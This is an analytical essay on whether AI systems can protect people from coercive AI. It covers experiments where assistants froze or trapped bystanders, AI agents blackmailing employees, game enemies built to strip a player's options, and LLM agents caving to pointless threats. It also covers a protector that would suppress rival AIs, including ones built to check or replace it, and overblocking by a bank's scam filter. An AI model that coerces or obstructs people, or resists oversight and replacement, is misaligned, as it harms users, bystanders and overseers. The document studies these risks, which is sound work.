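A bystander is someone an AI system affects while serving somebody else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. This is a side effect of an objective that doesn't account for the rest of the team.

To measure the loss, they compare two assistants in the same surroundings with the same people:

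Disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The calculation adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If the total is 40 bits with the reference assistant and 30 with the trained one, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander by 10 bits. A negative difference would mean that it had helped him.

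Their theorem gives a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose that, compared with the reference assistant, the trained assistant takes ten more actions that help the user but take at least 0.2 bits each from the bystander. He loses at least 2 bits from these actions. If everything else the assistant does differently gains him at most 1.5 bits, he ends up worse off. The proof is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on how much the user gains. But the theorem shows that the harm depends on how often an assistant takes such actions, not only on how many chances it has to take them.

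To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues generated small worlds on a 5 × 5 grid, each with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Both people walk towards goal squares, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. Boxes hem the user in at the start, so she needs help. The assistant learns by trial and error either to raise her empowerment or to help her reach the goal it infers she has. Neither objective gives any weight to the bystander. The table shows how often he lost empowerment, in 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

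| What the assistant can do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

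Most of these figures are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts any loss, however small, and an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. The 96% is much stronger evidence of a problem. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. They suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing him removes. An assistant with the empowerment objective gains less by freezing him, because its calculation already treats his movements as random and it plans around him.

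They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, the 27% figure is low because the assistant's model of the bystander is crude, and an assistant that predicted his movements accurately might have a reason to freeze him.

Other assistants hindered bystanders less directly. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped behind a box in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and moving the box would not have helped the user.

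The corner case shows that the measure depends heavily on its reference assistant, which acts at random. A random assistant will sometimes free a trapped person by luck, so an assistant that ignores him counts as disempowering him, even though he would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The measure also looks only three steps ahead and assumes random movement, so it can detect a box in the bystander's way but not an assistant that is ready to put one there. The bystanders also don't adapt, whereas a real colleague who kept finding the meeting rooms taken would complain or get an assistant of his own.

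An obvious remedy is for the assistant to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, in which each person had to fetch a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% and did not significantly change it in the rest. Overall, the bystander earned significantly more reward for reaching his goals, and the user earned significantly less.

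The joint objective therefore helps about half the time, but it makes the assistant less helpful to its user, and someone who pays for a personal assistant may not want that. It also requires a decision about how much weight each person gets. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally but point out that there is no agreed answer to whom an assistant should put first. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a busy office.

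A personal defender has the same problem. Suppose the employee's loyal agent learns that messages from certain colleagues often come before trouble. It could lock their accounts, the office equivalent of freezing them, but that would remove options from people who have threatened nobody. The agent might also learn that it works better to threaten to report a colleague to his manager unless he stops writing to her. From his point of view, the defender would then be a coercive AI. If everyone in the office had a defender, everyone would also be a bystander to other people's defenders. The experiments had only one assistant in each world, so they don't show whether rival defenders would restrain each other or make things worse.

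### The coercer's own freedom

Now suppose the blackmailing agent works for one of the employee's colleagues. He has goals too, and an AI that doesn't judge goals will count his along with hers.

In a made-up example, the employee and the colleague can each spend the afternoon in any of eight ways, so each has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of freedom. He then blackmails her so effectively that he decides how both of them spend it. He can now choose any of 64 combinations, which gives him 6 bits, and she can only do as he says, which leaves her with 0 bits. The total is still 6 bits, so by this measure he has done no harm. If the blackmail also gave him one new option of his own, it would count as an improvement.

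Designers could respond by giving more weight to people with less power, by excluding options to control others, or by fixing a list of equal rights. The table compares the first two approaches with the plain sum. It adds a case where a man with two options blackmails a director with 64 into letting him make one of her yes-or-no decisions. The weighted score uses Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse formula with ξ = 1.

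| Situation | Victim's bits | Blackmailer's bits | Plain sum | Weighted score | Sum without control over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues, before | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Two colleagues, after | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Director and weaker man, before | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Director and weaker man, after | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.83 | 6 |

Weighting works well for the two colleagues, because the blackmail leaves one of them with nothing. But it also counts the blackmail of the director as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham build their formula on the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving something from someone who has more to someone who has less is an improvement, as long as it doesn't simply reverse their positions. Blackmailing the powerful can be such a transfer, and so can taxing them. The formula gives both the same score if they move the same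 amount of power. Inequality matters, but the weights depend only on how much power people have, not on how they got it.

Leaving out control over others gives the right answer in both cases. The debate about what counts as a liberal right offers some support for this idea. *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* gives the example of someone with the right to choose whether his neighbour is executed without trial. It argues that nobody would call this a liberal right, because such rights concern matters that affect their holder personally. The AI likewise ignores only the blackmailer's power to control what someone else does, and still counts every freedom that is really his.

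It is hard to decide which options the measure should leave out. A manager who sets a deadline controls part of her staff's week, and a parent controls most of a small child's day. If the measure ignored all such authority, taking it away would not count as a loss. If it ignored only illegitimate authority, the designers would need a theory of legitimacy, which they already lacked when choosing a moral baseline for threats.

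Coercion can also be a means to a goal that doesn't involve controlling anyone. In the password case, the colleague may only want to get into the company's systems. "Has access" looks like an ordinary goal, so it would stay on his list however he planned to achieve it. To disregard what he gained through the threat, the AI would again need a way to recognise threats.

### A list of equal rights

Rights work differently because they aren't added into a total. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes that civilian AI systems treat an agreed set of negative human rights as limits on everything else they do. A negative right protects a person from interference, whereas a positive right entitles her to something, such as an education. The set would almost certainly include the rights to life, property and security of the person.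 Bajgar and Horenovsky chose rights over human values in general because most countries already recognise some basic protections, even if they disagree about why.

A short list doesn't settle particular cases, so under this proposal an action respects human rights if a chosen court, or a similar body, would rule that it does. The AI would learn from past cases to predict these rulings, and would drop any plan it expected the court to rule against. A ruling usually depends on which rights are relevant, whether the action interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, never give way to others, but most can. When free speech conflicts with privacy, for example, a court weighs them in the circumstances of the case.

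This gives a sensible result in the blackmail case. The colleague has a right to free speech, but a court is unlikely to extend it to publishing someone's medical emails in retaliation for her refusing him a password. He also has no right to the password, and his gain from the blackmail isn't counted. His life, liberty and property are still protected as much as hers, which limits what a protective AI may do to stop him.

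Human rights give bystanders less protection. Freezing a person would interfere with his liberty, but an assistant that books every meeting room violates nobody's human rights. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) says that AI systems should follow social preferences where a society clearly has them. Where it doesn't, social norms can't guide the AI. This is probably true of most office conflicts, so the AI would still need weights to settle them.

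Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that their proposal is also incomplete. They describe the task of predicting rulings but don't offer a technical solution. They deliberately leave out positive duties because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide things such as health care. As a result, nothing on the list would require the scheduling assistant to help the employee.

Almost any action carries a tiny chance of violating a right, so they suggest a very large but finite penalty for violations, which allows the AI to act when the chance is small enough. But a large enough gain could outweigh any finite penalty, even though they want rights to take precedence over the system's other goals.

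It is probably best to let rights settle the most serious conflicts and to guide the AI in the rest with a measure that favours the weaker party and does not count illegitimate control. The designers would still have to decide which control is legitimate, but fewer cases would depend on their decision.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights are supposed to let each person decide some matters for themselves. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small set of such matters can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

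His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. They rank the possible outcomes like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book would do less damage in his own hands than in Lewd's. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Now suppose that each of them has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself:

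- If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides. Nobody reading it is therefore better than Prude reading it.
- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides. Lewd reading it is therefore better than nobody reading it.
- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too.

The three judgements form a cycle, so whichever outcome a planner picks, they rank another above it. Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule that must work for every possible set of preferences can both obey the Pareto principle and let at least two people each decide one matter of their own.

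*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two men's choices aren't independent, because at most one of them can read the only copy. But a second copy wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose both men reading is the worst outcome for Prude and the best for Lewd, and their other rankings stay the same. If each decides for himself, Prude won't read and Lewd will, but both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd not. The conflict arises because each cares so much about what the other reads.

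An AI that protected each man's control over his own reading would therefore have to accept a result that both like less than another. If it instead always acted on unanimous preferences, it would give the book to Prude, who would put it down if the choice were his. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't use people's actual preferences, so the contradiction doesn't arise, but it may still produce results that everyone would like to change. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) finds the same conflict in training a language model on human feedback. Respecting what each rater is entitled to decide can lead to an answer that all the raters like less than another.

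Changing the definition of freedom doesn't help much. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's republican freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox. Liberals can avoid the paradox by assuming that people's preferences won't produce the circle, for instance because they mind their own business. Republicans can't easily make this assumption, because they want a person's freedom to be secure even if other people's wishes change.

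Another way to resolve the conflict is to let people trade. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to Sen's reading of the case, in which the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. If Prude freely agrees to read it so that Lewd won't, the result doesn't seem illiberal, since Prude's right gave him the final say and he used it to make a deal. For a protective AI, this seems a better rule than overriding either man, because the AI can leave them to negotiate. But the deal is hard to enforce, because Prude would still rather not read the book once Lewd has given it up, and an AI that held him to the deal would have to monitor his reading.

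The blackmail case shows why an AI can't accept every agreement. Once threatened, the employee would rather send the password than have her secret exposed, and the blackmailer would rather have the password than publish the emails. An AI that considered only those two outcomes would conclude that both parties agreed and help her send it. Before an AI treats an agreement as a free use of someone's rights, it has to know what that person could have chosen if nobody had threatened them.

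## Could a protective AI hold off a coercive one?

A protective AI that recognises a threat must still counter the agent behind it, which may be just as capable and bound by fewer rules. In simple games, simulated protectors have done well against opponents that couldn't adapt to them. Work on real contests is mostly theoretical, and the theory is less encouraging.

### Games with an enemy

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to protect one agent, the leader, in a simulated game of tag. They first trained a group of pursuers to hunt the leader and trained the leader to flee, then froze the behaviour of both and added three helpers. The helpers earned points for the leader's "immediate choice", which is the entropy of its next move, or how hard that move is to predict. The leader's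 next move is harder to predict when it has several escape routes than when it is cornered and has only one sensible move. The helpers also lost a few points for leaving the playing area.

Although this reward had no term for the chase, the helpers learned to get in the pursuers' way. Over five training runs, the pursuers caught the leader less often with these helpers than with no helpers or with helpers that moved at random. These helpers also did better than helpers that shared the leader's penalty for being caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that those helpers learned less because the penalty came only when the leader was caught, whereas immediate choice changes at every step.

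This was an easy test. The pursuers couldn't see the helpers and had stopped learning before the helpers arrived, so they never tried to get round them. Immediate choice would also be a poor measure of freedom in an office. Blackmail and an excellent job offer both make an employee's reply more predictable, so the measure would count both as a loss of freedom.

The helpers' reward could also backfire. In a small maze without pursuers, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the leader from entering a dead end that contained the leader's goal, because the leader would have had few possible moves inside. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

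Games researchers have built both a protector and an attacker from the same formula. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion for the player of a dungeon game. On each turn it picks the action with the highest expected score:

Score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × companion's influence on what the player perceives + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment

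The middle term keeps the companion close enough to help. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when that enemy posed no danger to the companion. When the companion and the player both faced enemies and the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged first and then rescued the player. When the hit would have killed the player, the companion saved the player and died.

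The player also had a weapon, and an early version of the companion stayed out of range because it treated the player as a possible killer. The researchers had to make it ignore any player action that would probably destroy it. Without similar trust, a protective AI might defend itself against the people it is supposed to serve.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turned the companion into an enemy by giving the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5. The enemy blocked the player's path and, once it could push, shoved the player into lava and cut off every way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just enough to prevent death, because a live player too weak to escape gave it something to control. When its own empowerment had less weight, it let the player die.

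A blackmailer has a similar reason to keep the employee's secret, since publishing it would end the blackmailer's hold over her. The two games also suggest that a protector would be easy to turn into an attacker. Both roles require a good model of what a person can do, and the sign of one number determines whether the AI adds to that person's options or removes them.

Both papers describe a few scenes that the researchers designed, and neither gives success rates. The companion's enemies always shot at or chased whoever was nearest, and the player in the later game had no companion. Putting the companion and the opponent in the same dungeon would be a more informative test. The enemies also chased, pushed and shot without making threats, whereas a blackmailer would rather not carry out its threat.

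### When a threat pays

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose the blackmailing agent gains 3 points if the employee sends the password. If she refuses, carrying out the threat costs it 1 point, perhaps because publishing the emails helps the security team to find it. If p is the chance that she gives in, the agent's expected gain is:

3p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

The threat therefore has a positive expected value only if p is above 25%. In general, p has to exceed the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

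| Situation | Gain if she yields | Cost of carrying out the threat | Threat pays if her chance of yielding exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Publishing costs the agent almost nothing | 3 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| The agent loses its accounts if it publishes | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| The password expires within an hour | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The second row is plausible for software because an AI agent can send a batch of emails for almost nothing, so blackmail could be profitable even if only one victim in 300 gave in. A protector can therefore achieve a lot by making the agent worse off if it publishes or by making the password less useful.

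A protective AI can also make the employee less likely to yield by reducing the harm from exposure. Suppose she rates the harm of losing the password at 4 points and the harm of exposure at 10. She is better off giving in if she thinks the agent is more than 40% likely to publish after a refusal. If the security team can intercept most of the emails, reducing the harm of exposure to 3, she is better off refusing even if she is certain that the agent will publish.

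A protector could try to deter blackmail by making it impossible to give in, but people who are threatened anyway would be worse off on average. Suppose 100 agents are each ready to blackmail someone at the company for a password. A victim loses 4 points by giving in and 10 by refusing, because the agents publish whenever they are refused. Without protection, 60% of victims give in, so the total loss is 60 × 4 + 40 × 10 = 640 points. If the company announces that its protective AI will block any password sent under threat, and only 10 agents still try, the total loss falls to 100 points. But each of those 10 victims loses 10 points, compared with an average of 6.4 if the AI had let them choose. If more than 64 agents still try, because they haven't heard of the policy or don't believe it, the policy does more harm than good.

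All of this assumes that the agent carries out its threat. Once the employee has refused, the agent loses a point and gains nothing by publishing the emails, so a human blackmailer in its position might not publish them. An agent programmed to always follow through would, and more victims will give in if they know this. A protector also gains by committing itself to refuse. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and if both commit, the agent publishes the emails.

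### Threatening people to move the AI

An AI that values human freedom can itself be extorted. Suppose the company has its protective AI hold the password. The agent can then threaten the AI instead of the employee, saying it will publish her emails unless the AI releases the password. If the AI weighs the losses as she would, at 4 points for the password and 10 for the emails, it will release the password whenever it thinks the agent is more than 40% likely to follow through.

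*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann's blog post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that any AI that controls important resources and works out what people want could face this problem. Another AI that wanted those resources might threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate human preferences, such as killing people.

Giving priority to the people with the least power can make a protective AI easier to extort. Suppose ten employees have 3 bits of power each. The agent is certain to carry out its threat, which is to reduce one of them to 0 bits unless the AI accepts a change that leaves all ten with 2.5 bits. Refusing leaves 27 bits in total and conceding leaves 25, so an AI that adds up the bits refuses. Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 prefers whichever choice gives the smaller sum:

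- Refuse: 9 × 1/8 + 1 = 2.13
- Concede: 10 × 2^(−2.5) = 1.77

Their robot would concede. The extra weight on the weakest person lets an attacker put pressure on the robot with a single hostage.

A fixed rule against releasing the password would avoid this, but the hostage would bear the harm. An AI without such a rule could still consider the further threats that conceding would invite. If releasing one password led to two similar demands, and the AI gave in to those as well, it would lose 12 points by conceding and 10 by refusing. The AI would then refuse, but only if it could predict how other attackers would react.

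### Redirecting the threat

Baumann proposes giving an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that exists only to attract threats. In his example, Alice fears being killed by an extortionist, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out this threat, she survives and he gains nothing useful.

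The company's designers could make their protective AI care as much about the agent burning its own money as about the agent publishing the emails. Suppose burning the money also costs the agent 1 point, and the AI gives in to 60% of threats of either kind:

| What the agent threatens | Employees' expected loss | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| To publish the emails | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 |
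| To burn its own money | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 |

The employees do better and the agent does no worse. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes surrogate goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied in a 2022 paper. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that nobody ends up worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. The designers don't have to work out which side has the stronger position, and the blackmailer has no reason to oppose the change.

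It seems absurd for the AI to hand over a real password to prevent a harmless bonfire. But if it ignored threats to burn money, the agent would go back to threatening people. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from getting what they demand or from using it to become more powerful. They only make the threats harmless when someone carries them out, and even this depends on several conditions:

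- The surrogate goal must not interfere with anything else the AI does. For instance, it shouldn't campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The goal could switch on only when someone makes a threat, but then the AI would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.
- One action must not violate both goals. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for Alice, because killing her would count twice.
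- The attacker must believe that the AI really has the surrogate goal. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten people after all.
- The two threats must be about equally attractive to the attacker. If burning money is harder than publishing emails, the agent will prefer to publish. If it is easier or carries less legal risk, more agents will make threats. In the example above, the employees would be worse off if the number of threats rose to more than about 2.7 times its original level.

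The last condition is hard to meet even if the designers get everything else right. The effort and resources a threat requires change over time and differ between attackers, and Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. Having many protectors creates another problem. If ten AIs care about the same employee, threatening her pressures all ten, whereas threatening one AI's surrogate goal pressures only that AI, so the attacker may prefer to threaten her. A shared surrogate goal would avoid this, but each AI might gain by choosing a different one.

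Surrogate goals also help only when the attacker deals with the AI. Baumann doubts that people could deliberately change their own goals this way, so an agent that can write to the employee directly can still frighten her by threatening real harm.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, using 101 written scenarios and older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent spreading the rumours. The researchers wanted a model to give in equally often in both versions.

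Simply instructing the models to respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the ordinary threat worked poorly, but dividing the job among three prompts worked much better. The first prompt has the model check whether the text contains a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and the third has it respond to the rewritten text without mentioning surrogate goals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further on examples) worked about as well.

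The three prompts had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the prompts changed how often models tried to save it by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The prompts were less reliable with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that it gave usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios.

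This is good evidence that designers can make a model respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way. But the threats were fixed texts and the models could only give in or refuse, so it is still untested whether attackers would believe a model had the surrogate goal.

### Agents that give in too easily

Deterrence and surrogate goals both depend on the defender responding sensibly to threats. In Oesterheld and colleagues' early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. An example of a pointless threat is to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the other side suspends a campaign. The researchers suggest that the models had seen very few pointless threats in training, since people usually threaten things that their victims want to prevent. Other models never gave in to any threat. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before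 they could test surrogate goals.

If a protective AI had this weakness, the blackmailer could succeed with a threat about pizzas and wouldn't need the employee's emails. Newer models may handle such threats better, but the agents that gave away private emails in the study Cheong and colleagues cite did so without being threatened.

A personal defender would also have to deal with other AI agents that are trying to get something from its user. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay them. Microsoft built it partly to measure how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. This is closer to a defender's job than answering a single written threat, because the two sides can exchange messages before the customer's agent commits. The stakes are usually lower, though,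 since a customer's agent that is tricked may only waste money, while a defender could give away its user's medical records.

### Copying the attacker

If designers fix these weaknesses and the defenders' AI is as capable as the attackers', whether that is enough depends partly on whether the defenders can copy the attackers' strategies. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. Under this assumption, if a hostile AI with 1% of the world's computers could double its holdings by investing well, people with the other 99% could double theirs too, and the AI's share would remain 1%.

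Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments and discussed ways it could fail. Coercion is one of the clearest cases where it fails, because the two sides don't have the same things to lose. The employee has a body, a job and a medical history, and the agent has none of these. A hostile AI could threaten to release a deadly virus unless people hand over a tenth of their computers. People can't copy this strategy, because an AI that doesn't need people has little reason to fear a virus.

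The defender also follows rules that the attacker ignores. A protective AI that has to be honest can't invent people to argue on its side, as the agent in the AISI incident did. The attacker can also fail more often and still succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Letting people stay in charge also limits a protective AI. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands her goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. The gap would be larger if hostile AI systems exploited those mistakes. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't have to follow only narrow instructions. A person could want it to acquire resources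 while keeping her in control of them, and the AI could use all the knowledge hostile systems have about which resources are worth having.

That reply works better for investing than for an attack that is over in seconds. If the assistant has to ask the employee before it changes her password, the blackmailer may get in while she is at lunch, but if it acts without asking, it is making decisions for her. Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Similarly, one of the employee's colleagues may have installed the blackmailing agent because it was good at writing reports.

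Defenders also have some advantages. They can ask for help openly, report the agent to the police, and get the company that hosts it to shut it down, whereas the agent has to hide. People can also refuse to go along, as the software maintainer in the AISI incident did. These advantages may outweigh the attacker's as long as coercive AI depends on computers and accounts that other people control. They would help much less against an AI that had its own computers and no longer needed to hide.

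### Stopping rivals before they act

If strategy-stealing fails or is too hard to make work, Wei Dai suggests two other directions. Someone could try to gain enough of an advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or could try to get the world's governments to prevent them together. The first resembles Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper. It is attractive because the blackmailer never gets to make a threat, so nobody has to be a hostage or suffer for the sake of deterrence.

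To do this, the protector would have to inspect everyone's AI systems, including the harmless ones. It would also make mistakes. Suppose there are a million AI agents, of which 100 would become coercive, and the protector identifies 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would shut down 99 dangerous agents and about 10,000 harmless ones that people were using. These mistakes would be hard to discover, because nobody could observe what an agent would have done if it hadn't been shut down.

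The protector would also have to stay ahead of every possible rival, so it would need more computers and authority whenever someone else's AI improved. One of those rivals might be an AI that people had built to check on the protector or replace it. If the protector was convinced that people were safer with it in charge, it would have a reason to suppress that AI too. Anyone who directed the protector could have a competitor's product classified as coercive. Joint control by governments would make this kind of abuse harder, but it would still require the same surveillance and power to shut systems down.

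Whether a takeover by the protector looks worthwhile depends on how far people trust it. Suppose coercive agents leave each person with 2.8 bits of power, and a protector that suppressed them all would raise that to 3. If there is a 10% chance that the protector will turn against people and block whatever they try to do, each goal has a 90% chance of success and counts as 0.9², or 0.81, of a goal. Each person then has only 2.70 bits, so people are better off living with the coercive agents. If the chance is 1%, each person has 2.97 bits and the takeover looks worthwhile. People would have to estimate that chance beforehand, because afterwards no other AI would be strong enough to correct their mistake.

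## Can an AI protect people without deciding for them?

Even a bank's software can take a decision away from someone by refusing a payment. Suppose a retired man has spent every evening for three months talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend. It has persuaded him to send all his savings, $200,000, to an account that its operator controls. When he asks his bank to make the transfer, the bank's protective AI suspects what has happened.

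The employee in the password case knew that somebody was threatening her, but the saver thinks he is doing what he wants. The AI therefore has to judge which of his choices are his own before it can protect them. In one version, the companion has told him that the account belongs to a fund that doubles its investors' money every year, but no such fund exists. In another, it has gradually convinced him, without telling him anything false, that wealth is a burden and that its operator's religious community should have the money instead of his children.

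The AI can find out whether a fund exists, but it can't check a conversion in the same way, because he knows where the money is going and wants it to go there. John Christman's test is whether he would feel alienated from the decision on critical reflection, but he has been reflecting with the companion every evening. He might have reached the same view by talking to a priest, and few people would want the bank to refuse him then.

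The AI will sometimes be wrong, too. Suppose 10,000 customers make large transfers and 100 of them are being manipulated. If the AI recognises 90% of those 100 and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest, it flags 90 people who need help and 495 who don't. About 85% of the people it interferes with are making their own choice, so it matters a great deal how much the interference burdens them.

### Four ways to intervene

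*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable people, complains that existing methods set safety against autonomy and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. The bank's AI has at least four responses available. Soft paternalism, which never overrides a substantially voluntary choice, treats them differently:

| Intervention | What happens to the transfer | When soft paternalism permits it |
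|---|---|---|
| Inform | The AI explains its suspicion, then does as he asks | Always |
| Delay and ask again | The money waits a day, then he decides | While it is unclear whether he knows the facts |
| Block unless he insists | The transfer fails unless he takes an extra step | Until his insistence shows that he knows the facts |
| Block outright | The AI refuses however often he asks | Only while his choice is not substantially voluntary |

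Informing him isn't paternalistic if the AI doesn't frighten or mislead him, because he keeps every option he had. Under the specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow such documents, the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice. An AI could also point out the companion's tactics, which is the idea behind the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026).

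Warnings often fail, though, judging by Singapore's experience with scams. The Straits Times' *'Only later did I realise how stupid I was'* (2026) describes an 85-year-old who went to his bank to send $110,000 to people posing as the police. The staff talked to him for at least an hour. He called one of them a scammer and told her, "This is my money, and I have the right to transfer it to anyone." He left to find another way to pay, and the bank froze his account. Police officers and his son convinced him later that day that it was a scam, and he returned to the bank the next day to apologise.

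Delay works best when someone is being rushed. In The Straits Times' *'They said I had to appear in court'*, a behavioural scientist at a bank says that scammers use fear and urgency to put people in a "hot state" in which they don't stop to think. Singapore's banks introduced a 24-hour cooling period in October 2025. But the saver's companion has never rushed him, and a day's delay gives it another evening with him. The AI protecting him would do better to use the delay to bring in somebody he trusts.

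Blocking the transfer unless he insists is only a small inconvenience to honest customers, but a manipulator can coach him to insist. Asking him to explain in his own words where the money is going would be more informative. If he says it is going to a fund that will double it, he is still deceived. If he says that the community will keep it and his children will get nothing, he knows what he is doing, and a soft paternalist has to let the transfer through.

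The hardest case for outright blocking is someone who has heard the truth and doesn't believe it. If the man at Mill's bridge is told that it is damaged and thinks the onlooker is lying, he still isn't choosing to fall into the river, so a soft paternalist could go on holding him back. But the same reasoning would justify stopping an investor who ignores every economist's warning about a share. The AI could limit this by blocking only while it has good evidence that someone is sustaining the false belief to get the money. That would stop the transfer to the fake fund, but not the investor or the transfer to the religious community. Only a hard paternalist would block the transfer to the community outright, unless the AI treats the sender's new values as involuntary, in which case it has to explain why the priest's convert is different.

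In Singapore, police can order banks to stop a person's transactions if they have reason to believe that the person will pay a scammer and everything else has failed. The person can still get money for living expenses. Sun (2025), who presented the bill to parliament as a minister of state in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, said that people who sent the money themselves accounted for 94% of scam losses in the first nine months of 2024. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times. After 180 days it lapses even if the person still means to pay, so the law in effect imposes a very long delay. Sun said that responsibility then lies with the individual.

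AsiaOne's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* describes the first person to receive an order, a woman in her seventies. Over three years she had sent $600,000 to scammers who used AI to impersonate Musk on video calls. While the order was in force, she tried to sell her home and told her husband she wanted a divorce. The order lasted the full six months and didn't change her mind, though her daughters say it saved the family's remaining money. A man in his seventies who had put $8,000 into a fake trading app still didn't believe the police after more than two weeks of conversations. He changed his mind two months into his order, when he tried to withdraw his profits from the app and couldn't.

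Six months of blocking therefore failed to persuade one person, and it was the app that persuaded the other. The police seem to have helped publicise both cases, so these cases may show the law at its best. The police have at least used the power sparingly. Sun expected them to issue five to ten orders a month, but they issued 14 in about the first nine months of the law.

### Help that takes no view of what is good

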